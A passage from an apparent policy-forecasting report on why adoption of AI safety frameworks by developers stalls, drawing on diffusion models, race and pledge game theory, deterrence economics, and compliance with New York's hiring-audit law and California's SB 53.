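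Maier and Scherer then repeated the forecast with ceilings of 10, 20 and 30 million. After updating, the average forecasts for 20 million and above were very similar up to 2040, and the one for 10 million dropped below them only after 2030. They consider forecasts up to four years ahead quite stable whichever ceiling is used. This suggests that a forecaster can estimate how many companies will have adopted a measure in three years without knowing the ceiling precisely. But it also means that the registrations can't be used to choose between ceilings that differ by a factor of two or more. The published ranges leave out this uncertainty because each one holds the ceiling fixed. A forecaster who needs the final level should give the ceiling its own range, even if that range comes almost entirely from the prior.

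### Telling a pause from a ceiling

When coverage stops rising, the curve alone can't show whether it has reached its ceiling. Three checks help, and they work best together.

**Growth by subgroup.** A total can hide different trends in different groups. According to APPA Renovables' *El autoconsumo consolida su aportación pero encadena tres años de contracción* (2026), Spain's market for new self-consumption solar power shrank in 2025 for the third year in a row, but the residential part grew slightly, to 368 megawatts. One small rise is weak evidence of a recovery, but it counts against Spanish households as a group having reached their limit.

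Comparing when adoption slows in different groups can also help explain why it slowed. If groups are running out of willing adopters, those with the highest coverage should usually slow first. If all of them slow at once, whatever their coverage, a shared cause such as a price change is more likely. Callau-Boix and colleagues fitted separate curves to Catalonia's 42 districts and found that most peaked at nearly the same time. They took this as support for their model, but the end of high electricity prices could have produced the same pattern.

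New adoptions can fall because few candidates are left, or because the hazard rate, the chance that a remaining candidate adopts in a given period, has fallen. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 firms have adopted a measure, 100 more adopt the next year, and 50 adopt the year after. Which explanation is right depends on how many firms could ever adopt.

| | If 700 firms could ever adopt | If all 1,000 could |
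|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 of 200 remaining (50%) | 100 of 500 remaining (20%) |
| Second year | 50 of 100 remaining (50%) | 50 of 400 remaining (12.5%) |

If there are 700 potential adopters, the hazard rate is unchanged and adoption has slowed only because fewer firms are left to adopt, so coverage is close to its ceiling. If there are 1,000, the hazard rate has fallen by more than a third. Either conditions have got worse for everyone, which suggests a pause, or the most willing firms have already adopted and the rest are more resistant, as with American seat belts. Comparing subgroups can help show which. The test needs a count of potential adopters that doesn't come from the fitted curve, because a fitted ceiling that is too low will always make it look as if few firms are left.

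**Pending changes in rules or cost.** The forecaster should also list any such changes that could move the ceiling. Catalonia's solar register is an extreme example. By September 2015 it held 41 installations and growth had stopped. A logistic curve fits the data up to then very well and has a ceiling of 41.8, with a standard error of 0.4. The next installation was registered in June 2016, and eight years later there were more than 112,000.

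Callau-Boix and colleagues link the stop to Spain's "sun tax" of October 2015, which applied to grid-connected systems above 10 kilowatts. Small systems were exempt, but their numbers stopped growing too, perhaps because people were confused about the rules. Someone who knew about the tax could have guessed that the plateau was temporary. It would still have been hard to predict when growth would restart, since it did so more than two years before the government repealed the tax.

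Two Spanish trade associations are now asking for similar changes. In *Solar self-consumption in Spain reaches 9.3 GW of installed capacity* (2026), UNEF warns that the current slowdown could get worse and asks for better rules on sharing one installation among several users. APPA Renovables wants tax deductions of at least 25 percent. Both associations have an interest in more support, but their demands help identify what could change the level at which adoption stops rising. Easier sharing would matter most in the apartment blocks where adoption is now lowest.

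The same checks give mixed results for the Seoul signatories. None of the three Chinese companies has published a framework, compared with twelve of the other seventeen (71 percent). Among the seventeen, publication stopped after March 2025 although five companies still had no full framework, which fits a shared cause such as the passing of the deadline. The hazard rate fell to zero while eight candidates remained, so publication didn't stop for lack of candidates. But as the hazard model showed, we can't tell from the record whether the eight are unwilling or waiting for a reason to act. Their response to a new deadline, or to a law that applies to some of them, would be better evidence than another year of unchanged counts.

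## Why adoption stalls

The eight Seoul signatories without a full framework may find one too costly, be waiting for a rival to act, or see nothing to gain from publishing. The number of frameworks would stay flat in each case, but a different event would make it rise again. To tell these causes apart, a forecaster needs other evidence, such as which companies have not adopted a measure, which have dropped it, and how thoroughly adopters implement it.

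### Unequal costs and benefits

The simplest reason adoption stalls is that only some companies gain from adopting a measure. Adoption rises until it reaches the share of companies that gain, then levels off.

The best-known evidence comes from hybrid corn, whose rapid spread in Iowa was not typical of the whole country. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to each corn-growing area, using data from 31 states and 132 smaller districts, and compared when adoption began, how fast it spread and where it levelled off. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) summarizes how far adoption had progressed in each region by 1959.

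| Region | Share of corn acreage planted with hybrids |
|---|---|
| Most of the Corn Belt | Close to 100% |
| Deep South | Still rising, towards about 70–80% |
| Western Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas | Level at about 30–60% |

Hybrid corn yielded 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary varieties almost everywhere, but that percentage meant more extra corn on good land. A field that produced 50 bushels an acre gained 7.5 to 10 bushels, while one that produced 20 gained only 3 or 4. Where the average gain was large, no farmer lost money by switching. In the dry western areas, many would have lost money except on their better or irrigated land. Griliches found that the gain per acre and the number of corn acres per farm explained a good part of the differences in adoption ceilings.

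Poverty was a rival explanation for the slow spread of hybrid corn, since poor farmers usually had land that was bad for corn. The western fringe helps to separate the two explanations, because its land was bad for corn but its farmers weren't especially poor, and hybrids spread slowly there too.

Griliches estimated the ceilings roughly, plotting each record on special graph paper and adjusting the ceiling by eye until the points formed a straight line. He expected the ceilings to change if breeders produced better hybrids or the market for corn improved. A national total would have hidden the regional differences. Meyers and Rhode describe almost all American corn as hybrid by the mid-1950s, but this was not true in western Kansas.

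Adoption depends on the gain after costs. Suri's *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* estimated how much hybrid maize would raise different Kenyan farmers' yields. The farmers with the most to gain didn't plant it, because poor infrastructure made the seed expensive for them to obtain, while another group with smaller gains did. A forecaster who looked only at the benefits would have wrongly expected the first group to be the most likely to adopt.

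Costs limit how many firms adopt an AI safety measure. Suppose that 100 firms would each gain $6 million from adopting a measure, and that their costs are spread evenly from zero to $10 million. Sixty firms would adopt it. If a free tool cut every firm's cost by $2 million, 80 would. A small fine for not adopting would add very few firms, which is why weak penalties often leave adoption almost unchanged. If most of the benefit goes to the public, as it does when a developer prevents a biological attack, the $6 million is less than half of the total benefit, and adoption stops well below the level that would be best for society.

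The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index fits this account. Four of the nine companies it covers had signed the whole EU code of practice, and none had run controlled trials of how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm. The trials take far more effort than signing, but they also take longer, so effort alone may not explain the difference.

When a safety measure costs some groups of companies more than others, adoption should level off at a different point in each group. If it settles at about 90 percent among large firms and 40 percent among small ones, and the small firms know about the measure, cost is a likely reason for the gap. A cheaper version of the measure could then raise adoption a lot, while an awareness campaign would have little effect.

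### Adopters who drop out

Coverage can also stop rising while companies keep adopting, if others abandon the measure at the same pace. Let C be coverage, a the share of non-adopters who adopt each year, and d the share of adopters who drop out. The change in coverage over a year is:

a × (1 − C) − d × C

Coverage is steady when this equals zero, which happens at:

C = a ÷ (a + d)

If 30 percent of non-adopters adopt a safety measure each year and 10 percent of adopters drop it, the share of companies using it settles at 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 75 percent. Starting from zero, coverage would be 30 percent after one year, 48 percent after two and 69 percent after five. At 75 percent, 7.5 percent of all companies adopt the measure each year and another 7.5 percent drop it, so a forecaster who heard only about the new adopters would expect coverage to keep growing.

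The level at which adoption stalls depends only on the ratio of the adoption rate to the dropout rate. Doubling the adoption rate from 30 to 60 percent raises that level to 86 percent, and so does halving the dropout rate from 10 to 5 percent. Halving the dropout rate may well be cheaper, since existing adopters have already paid to set up the measure.

Both rates are averages, and dropouts may be less willing to adopt again than companies that have never tried. If so, the steady level would be lower than the formula gives. Dropouts may also be the companies that gained least from adopting. Suri reports that a large fraction of Kenyan households switched in and out of hybrid maize and fertiliser, and she estimates that the gain from hybrids was about zero for those who switched. Small changes in cost were enough to change their decision.

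METR twice counted the AI developers whose frameworks included a timetable for evaluations. Between the counts, one of nine adopters (xAI) dropped out and one of three non-adopters (Meta) adopted. The formula gives a steady level of 75 percent, the same share as in both counts, because equal numbers joined and left. With only one company moving each way, the estimated rates are little better than guesses.

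Adoption can stall because companies let safety measures lapse after adopting them. Totals don't show this, so a forecaster has to track the same companies from one count to the next. The timing of the count also matters a lot. In payment-card security, many firms that passed an annual assessment had let their controls lapse within months.

### Waiting for others

A company may be willing to adopt a measure only after enough others have. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes such cases by giving each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. At the threshold, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs for that person. The paper's main example is a riot, where the chance of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but Granovetter also meant the model to cover strikes, migration and the adoption of new practices.

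Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. This threshold is 0 for one person, 1 for another, 2 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which prompts the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two prompt the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot.

If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody joins because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. A newspaper would describe the people in the first crowd as radicals and most of those in the second as law-abiding citizens, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

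The general rule uses F(x), the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If a share r has joined so far, the share in the next round is F(r). The process stops at the first point where:

F(r) = r

The spread of thresholds can matter as much as their average. Granovetter modeled 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people joined when the standard deviation was just under 12.2, and nearly everyone joined when it was just above. A survey of average willingness to adopt would not have shown the difference.

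Adoption also depends on whose behavior each actor weighs most heavily. In another of his examples, a man will join a riot once half the crowd has, and 48 of 100 people are already rioting. He has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom are rioting. If he counts each friend twice, he sees 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and joins. Similarly, an AI developer that pays most attention to its two closest rivals could adopt a safety measure after one of them does, regardless of how many other developers have.

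Some of these stalls are temporary because real people don't follow thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) gave each person a chance, averaging about 3 percent, of joining too early or holding back too long. They used the bell curve at its critical spread and compared groups of different sizes.

| Group size | With exact thresholds | With small random errors |
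|---|---|---|
| 100 | A quarter of the groups reached nearly everyone, and the rest stalled | All groups reached full participation within 25 rounds |
| 1,000 | On average 26% joined | All groups reached full participation within 10 rounds |
| 10 | On average 8% joined, with large differences between groups | Large differences remained after 100 rounds |

When adoption stalls at a gap between thresholds, some member of a large group usually acts early and fills the gap. A group of ten has wider gaps and fewer members who might act early by chance. Thousands of firms that deploy AI might therefore get past such a stall without help. The frontier developers could stay stuck, and a forecaster would have trouble predicting whether they will. These results come from simulations, and nobody has measured the thresholds of AI companies.

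The clearest sign that AI companies are waiting for each other is the conditional pause that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discussed in 2026. Each would pause only if all well-resourced developers paused at the same time, so in Granovetter's terms every company's threshold was close to 100 percent. Under his rule, it is then a stable outcome for no company to pause, even if all of them would prefer that everyone did. A verified agreement that binds them all at once would solve the problem, because no company would have to go first.

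When coverage is flat, it is hard to tell how close such a group is to moving. *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, published by Atlas of Science, reports that in experiments on committed minorities, a group at 22 or 23 percent of the population could look no more successful than one at 10 percent. In one case, a minority with no converts succeeded after gaining a single member. Companies that name their condition for adopting in advance, then adopt soon after somebody meets it, would be better evidence of waiting. Several companies adopting together is weaker evidence, since a deadline can also make them do that.

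### Competition between developers

A safety measure only has to be unattractive to adopt alone for companies to wait. In a race, a company that takes precautions also helps its rivals, because the precautions slow it down. Two families of models describe the consequences.

#### The race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

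A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. Against that, the team causes a disaster slightly more often in the 1/n of races it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when:

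s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. With µ at 2, five teams and full enmity, teams choose a safety level (s) of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The table applies the paper's formulas to other cases, also with µ at 2.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
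|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The risk always rises with enmity and usually rises with the number of teams. But adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ (the importance of skill) at 4 and e (enmity) at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom beats four others.

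In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams took more risks when they knew each other's capabilities, which surprised the researchers. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to do the same to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore chooses safety of 0.3 under full enmity (1) and 0.6 if enmity is half as strong. The result concerns knowledge of capability, so it isn't an argument against publishing safety policies. It does suggest that publishing the results of dangerous-capability tests could increase the danger, if rivals learn something from them that they can't learn from ordinary benchmark scores.

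The percentages describe a single race with one winner, in which teams have no customers, no regulator and no reputation to protect, so they are not forecasts.

#### When pledges and penalties work

Researchers use a second group of models to test whether safe behaviour can survive when companies copy whatever succeeds. *To regulate or not* (2019) introduced the original version, and *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) added pledges. Companies in a population of 100 meet in pairs and race for a large prize. A safe company moves at speed 1 and pays a small cost. A company that skips precautions moves at speed s, which is 1.5 in most of the examples, but with probability p a disaster follows and it loses everything.

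The prize is so large that the smaller costs and revenues hardly affect the result. If we count the value of the prize per round as 1 when a safe company wins it alone, the pay-offs are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival skips precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Company is safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Company skips precautions | 1.5 × (1 − p) | 0.75 × (1 − p) |

With p at 50 percent, two safe companies get 0.5 each and two unsafe ones get 0.375 each. But an unsafe company gets 0.75 against a safe rival, so both are tempted to skip precautions and end up worse off. At a speed of 1.5, this conflict exists when p is between 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, companies learn to be safe without any rule. Below 33 percent, the two companies get more in total when both skip precautions.

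That last result depends on the model's assumption that a disaster destroys the risk-taker's gains but harms nobody outside the race. If it also harmed the public by as much as the prize is worth, the 33 percent boundary would fall to about 17 percent, and greater public harm would lower it further. Han and colleagues treat penalties below the boundary as over-regulation, which would be a poor guide for risks such as an engineered pandemic.

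Han and colleagues ask how to encourage safety in the conflict zone without discouraging useful risks below it. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) had already studied penalties and rewards in the same race. If punishment is strong and puts little burden on whoever imposes it, penalising every unsafe company also suppresses risk-taking in much of the zone where p is low and risk-taking is beneficial in the model. Han and colleagues instead let two companies make a joint pledge before they race. Either can refuse without penalty, but a company that makes the pledge and breaks it loses speed.

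Pledges produced the better outcome in all three zones. When p was low, companies that openly refused to pledge dominated. When p was moderate, the most successful companies pledged, kept their pledge if the rival also pledged, and punished rivals that broke theirs. They also skipped precautions against rivals that refused to pledge, so refusing brought no advantage. When p was high, companies were safe without a pledge. Results were similar when an outside institution punished the violators, though a weaker penalty worked less well in the conflict zone.

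Strong punishment must not slow the punisher too much. In the favourable case, a cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher ends up ahead. In the unfavourable case, the punisher's own speed falls to zero, and some companies that pledge and cheat survive. The Seoul pledge had no such penalty for missing its deadline. A comparable penalty would be a regulator delaying a violator's next release, or a supplier withholding computing power. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the violator's public reputation, which would slow it down only if customers or staff cared.

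Like the first model, this one is a calculation, not evidence about real companies. Its population of 100 companies that copy each other's success is also an odd way to represent a market with a few leading developers.

#### Do developers' reasons fit?

Anthropic's main reason for its February 2026 revision was that pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace. That reasoning is close to the first model, as is Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a clear lead. The promise matches Armstrong and colleagues' result that, in a race with public information, the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. Anthropic's promise to match its rivals once all of them have strong protections resembles the successful strategy in Han's model without the punishment. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also allows it to adjust its requirements to what competitors do.

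Anthropic's change is also consistent with competitive pressure. It kept its existing safeguards but weakened its promise to stop, which is the precaution that would set a company back most in a race. A company that had merely lost interest in safety would have had less reason to keep the safeguards while weakening that promise.

Stated reasons are still weak evidence, because blaming rivals sounds better than admitting that a measure cost too much. Anthropic also gave reasons that would apply even without rivals, including ambiguous test results and a security standard that it probably couldn't meet without government help. A stronger test would be whether a developer that gained a clear lead became more careful, as the race models predict.

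The main counterargument is that safety can win customers. A bank doesn't want a chatbot that leaks account details, so a careful developer might gain sales as well as lose time. In the first model, this would make skipping precautions less useful for winning. Halving its usefulness would have the same effect as doubling µ from 2 to 4. With five teams, full enmity and private knowledge of capability, the risk of disaster would fall from 67 to 33 percent.

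Other industries give this some support. Companies often sought ISO 9000 certificates because customers asked for them, and American chemical distributors accepted strict audits partly because their suppliers were already inspecting them. But buyers mostly pay for protection against harm to themselves. Responsible Care fits that pattern, since it seems to have reduced accidents but not routine pollution. A bank benefits directly if a model keeps its data private, but has very little stake in whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon. Some customers want fewer restrictions, as Anthropic found when it lost its Pentagon contract.

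Competition will probably hold back safety measures that delay a release much more than measures that customers can see and value, which should keep spreading. If so, we would expect companies to make weaker commitments on anything that delays a release, to mention rivals when they revise their commitments, and to be more cautious when they have a comfortable lead.

### Symbolic adoption

Coverage sometimes rises steadily to a high level while the precautions themselves barely improve. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how this happens in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Organisations adopt formal programmes partly because governments, professions and the public expect them to, and they gain legitimacy from doing so whether or not the programmes help with the work. If a programme interferes with the work, the organisation keeps it formally in place but separates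 it from daily decisions and avoids close inspection.

Companies can have an incentive to publish a safety policy without carrying it out. Suppose a company spends 1 unit of money to publish a policy and gains reputation worth 5. Carrying it out would take another 10 units and add reputation worth only 2, because outsiders can't see the difference, so the company only publishes. If outsiders could see the difference and carrying out the policy added 12 instead of 2, the company would do both. Symbolic adoption can also slow real adoption at other companies, since a government that sees many published policies may decide that no law is needed.

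Adoption of frontier safety frameworks shows some signs of stalling. Twelve companies have published one, but the median quality score was near 18 percent, and the frameworks' depth rose only slightly between METR's two counts.

Low scores have other possible causes, though. The science of testing for dangerous capabilities is young, and a company acting in good faith may not know where to set a threshold. Published policies can also lead to real engineering, as with Anthropic's classifiers against weapons requests. To call adoption symbolic, a forecaster needs a case where a company didn't do something burdensome that its policy required. Few such cases have become public, partly because many of the commitments are too vague to break.

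When adoption stalls because companies adopt measures only symbolically, pushing for more signatories would raise coverage without reducing the risk. The gap between coverage and depth narrows only when outsiders can check what companies do and when the credit companies get depends on what those checks find. Even audits may fail if the auditors check documents. Responsible Care's compulsory certification, for example, had no discernible effect on emissions.

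### Too few assessors

Some measures need an outside expert, such as an auditor or a laboratory that can test a model for biological risks. Willing companies may then have to queue. The number of companies that can hold a current assessment at any time is at most:

assessments completed per year × years that each one stays valid

A shortage of assessors can stall adoption even when companies are willing to be audited. Suppose 200 companies want an audit, assessors can complete 40 a year, and each audit is valid for two years. At most 80 companies, or 40 percent, can have a current audit at any time. If companies release a new model every six months and each model needs its own audit, each company needs two audits a year, and the maximum falls to 20 companies, or 10 percent.

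Coverage rises by 40 companies in each of the first two years, then reaches this ceiling because renewals take up all the assessors' time. Growth stops abruptly instead of slowing gradually as it would on an S-curve. Waiting times and prices also rise. The European Union had this problem with medical devices. In 2023 it postponed the deadlines for recertifying them under a stricter law, largely because the approved certification bodies lacked the capacity to finish in time.

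For AI, the evidence is indirect. Anthropic reports that laboratory studies take too long to keep up with new models, and it has lengthened the maximum time between its full evaluations. Outside testers finished their work on one OpenAI model only after the company's staff were using it widely.

All three facts are consistent with a shortage of testing time, but none proves that willing companies can't find an assessor. OpenAI could have waited for its testers. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company obtains a truly independent review, but that could equally be because companies don't want one. Knowing whether assessors have waiting lists and rising fees or are looking for work would distinguish a shortage from a lack of demand.

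More trained assessors and shared tests that several companies can use would increase the number of assessments that can be valid at once. Letting each assessment stay valid for longer would also nominally increase that number, but it would mean relying on older results.

### Telling the causes apart

Several causes can act on the same company. Competition makes a precaution more expensive, so some companies hold out and others wait. A shortage of assessors raises their fees, which adds to the cost.

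Eight of the Seoul signatories have no full framework, and all three Chinese signatories are among them. If nationality made no difference, the chance of that would be about 5 percent, which suggests that the Chinese companies face different incentives, or that they watch each other more than they watch American companies. This is weaker evidence than the figure implies, because the calculation was made only after the pattern was noticed. A shortage of assessors can't explain the missing frameworks, since a company can write a framework without an assessor. Abandonment can't explain them either, because these companies never published a framework to withdraw.

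| Cause | Trace in the data | Change that would lift the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal costs and benefits | Groups level off at different heights, and holdouts know about the measure but gain little from it | A cheaper version, a subsidy, or a larger reward or penalty |
| Abandonment | A flat total with named companies both joining and leaving | Support for existing adopters, and checks between assessments |
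| Waiting for others | Companies state conditions, and adopt soon after a particular rival does | One prominent early adopter, or an agreement that takes effect for everyone at once |
| Competition | Companies weaken the commitments that cost most time and cite rivals, while clear leaders are more careful | Penalties that slow down violators at little cost to others, or customers who pay for safety |
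| Symbolic adoption | High coverage with low and nearly constant depth | Checks on what companies do, with credit only for results |
| Too few assessors | Steady growth that stops suddenly, with queues, late reports and rising fees | More assessors and shared tests |

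## Predicting compliance with binding rules

A law gives holdouts a new reason to adopt, because they may be penalized if they don't. In the earlier example of 100 firms, a small fine persuaded very few. A fine has to be larger when violators are less likely to pay it. The economist Gary Becker set out the calculation in *Crime and Punishment* (1968).

### The deterrence condition

Suppose that complying with a rule costs a company C. If it breaks the rule, it saves C but risks a fine, F. Let p be the chance that the regulator detects the breach and makes the company pay, so the fine costs the company p × F on average. A breach can also bring other losses, such as lawsuits and lost customers, and L is their expected value. A company that cares only about money will comply when:

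C < p × F + L

The table works through two illustrative cases, with L set to zero.

| | Fixed maximum fine | Fine based on turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | $1 million | 3% of $40 billion, or $1.2 billion |
| Chance of detection and payment | 50% | 5% |
| Compliance cost the fine justifies | $0.5 million | $60 million |

The second company is a tenth as likely to pay a fine, but the size of its fine justifies spending 120 times as much on compliance. The first fine resembles the one in California's law on frontier AI, and the second resembles the one in the EU's AI Act. Both cases assume the maximum fine, which regulators seldom impose. Fines at a tenth of the maximum would justify spending only $50,000 at the first company and $6 million at the second.

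Forecasters tend to overestimate the probability that a breach will be penalized, because a penalty requires several steps. Someone has to notice the breach, the regulator has to open a case and prove the breach, and the penalty has to survive an appeal. If each of these four steps has a 50 percent chance, the probability of a penalty is only about 6 percent.

Criminologists generally find that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity does. In Becker's formula, by contrast, doubling the fine deters as much as doubling the chance of paying it, so large, rare fines would be a cheap way to enforce a rule. Companies may calculate more carefully than individual offenders, but a manager who expects to leave before a case ends may also give little weight to a large, unlikely fine.

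Other losses from breaking a rule can matter more than the fine. Suppose a breach carries a 5 percent chance of a court order that delays a product and costs the company $200 million. That adds $10 million to the expected cost of the breach, twenty times as much as a 50 percent chance of a $1 million fine. A forecaster who considers only the maximum fine could therefore badly underestimate compliance.

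### What tax records show about detection

Becker's condition appears to fail for income tax. Suppose an American owes $1,000 in tax on money from odd jobs. If the chance of an audit is 1 percent, and the penalty for fraud is 75 percent on top of the tax, hiding the income costs $17.50 on average:

0.01 × $1,750 = $17.50

The Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency, estimates that people and companies voluntarily pay about 85 percent of their taxes on time, even though by this reasoning almost everyone should cheat.

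Henrik Kleven and four colleagues explained much of this puzzle in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011). Working with the Danish tax authority, they randomly assigned half of more than 40,000 taxpayers to thorough audits and left the rest unaudited. They found almost no evasion on income that an employer or bank also reported to the government, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Overall evasion was modest because employers or banks also reported most Danish income.

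The following year, the researchers sent letters threatening an audit to some taxpayers, again chosen at random. People who received a letter declared more of the income that only they reported, but not more of the income that the government already knew about, which they had little room to hide.

So the audit rate was the wrong value for p. If an employer reports a worker's pay, a computer can compare that figure with what the worker reports, without an audit. With a 95 percent chance of being caught, hiding $1,000 of tax would cost about $1,660 on average, so even a dishonest worker would pay. The pattern is similar in the United States, where the IRS estimates that taxpayers fail to report about 1 percent of wages but about 55 percent of income that almost nobody else reports to the agency.

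Third-party reporting doesn't fully explain tax compliance. Americans still declare nearly half of the income that is easiest to hide, although few face an audit. Some are presumably honest, and others may overestimate the risk. A forecast based on Becker's condition alone would probably underestimate compliance where detection is weak.

A forecaster can start by asking who, apart from the company, would have a record of a breach of an AI rule. Anyone can see that a report is missing from a website. A cloud provider knows roughly how much computing power a customer used, and the victim of a cyberattack may detect it before the developer responsible does. But if a developer skips a test inside its own laboratory, its staff may be the only people who know.

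### Escalating penalties

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should start gently and escalate only when a company resists. They drew this as a pyramid with persuasion at the base, where most cases should end. The higher levels are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, and finally the suspension or loss of a licence.

Warnings and small fines work because more severe penalties can follow. Suppose compliance costs a company $5 million. A 50 percent chance of a $1 million fine won't persuade it to comply. If continued refusal also carries a 10 percent chance of an order costing $200 million, the expected penalty rises by $20 million. The company should then comply as soon as it receives a credible warning, so the regulator would rarely issue the order.

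America's nuclear operators had a strong reason to listen to their own inspectors because a government regulator could close a plant. Such a threat can produce compliance without a fine, which makes the number of fines hard to interpret. A regulator that has fined nobody may have persuaded every company to comply, or may not have looked for violations. Counts of inspections, information requests and warnings help to distinguish the two.

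Graduated enforcement relies on the regulator getting a second chance, which is reasonable for late paperwork but not for an AI safety breach that could cause a catastrophe the first time.

### New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 is an early test of a binding AI rule for thousands of firms. The city adopted it in late 2021 and, after two delays, began enforcing it in July 2023. It covers employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. Each year, these employers must have an independent auditor compare how the tools treat people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. They must also post the results and tell applicants about the tools.

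*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after enforcement began, looking for audits and notices as a job seeker would. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit (5 percent) and 13 had posted a notice (3 percent).

#### Why 18 of 391 is not a compliance rate

Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers had to post anything. The city's rules apply only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the rules apply. The law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

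The next table shows how much the true rate could vary, assuming that all 18 employers with audits were covered and that the students found every posted audit.

| Share of the 391 employers that the law covers | Covered employers | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 90% |
| 10% | 39 | 46% |
| 25% | 98 | 18% |
| 50% | 196 | 9% |
| 100% | 391 | 5% |

The numerator is uncertain too. An employer may have posted its audit somewhere obscure, or posted one when it didn't have to. Employers can also send the notice by mail or email, so the 13 public notices may understate compliance with the notice requirement. *Null Compliance* takes its title from the fact that a missing document doesn't show whether an employer complied.

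Widespread evasion is still plausible. Surveys suggest that AI is common in recruitment, and employers have reasons not to publish their audits. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30 percent of men and 21 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Local Law 144 allows any result, but a ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation under federal discrimination law. An employer that posts a bad audit could therefore face a much more expensive case than an employer that posts nothing.

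Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but employers with worse results may also have kept their audits private or decided that the law didn't cover them. These audits are therefore poor evidence of the fairness of hiring tools in general.

#### Why employers had little to fear

The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. The city department responsible for enforcement waited for complaints, and *Null Compliance* reports no known complaints as of its publication. Applicants could rarely tell whether the law covered the tool used to assess them, so they had little basis for complaining.

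State auditors later examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The auditors also found at least 17 potential violations among 32 companies whose posted audits the department had reviewed, where the department had found one problem. They reported that city staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

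These figures allow a rough estimate of p. Suppose that someone complains about every violation by phone, that a quarter of the calls get through, and that the department recognises one violation in 17:

0.25 × (1 ÷ 17) ≈ 1.5%

At the maximum yearly fine, the expected penalty would be about $8,000. This estimate is crude, because the 17 cases were only potential violations and callers have other ways to complain. But most violations probably drew no complaint, which would make p even lower. The fine alone would not have persuaded an employer to comply if the audit, including the legal risk of publishing it, cost more than a few thousand dollars.

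The auditors' finding also covers companies that did post an audit, so some of the 18 employers the students counted may have broken the law too.

The department agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. If it does so, recorded violations should rise at first because it will detect more of them, even if more employers are complying, and a forecaster could easily mistake that rise for a fall in compliance.

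To calculate a compliance rate, the city needs to know how many employers use covered tools. It could get that number, which better detection would not provide, by requiring every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. Failing to file would then be a violation, as it is with tax returns.

### California's law on frontier developers

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The companies that must comply are therefore far easier to count than under New York's law, although outsiders often have to estimate how much computing power a company used.

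National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it, but employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers can bring their own cases. The table lists the main duties of large developers and who might notice a breach.

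| Duty | Who could notice a breach |
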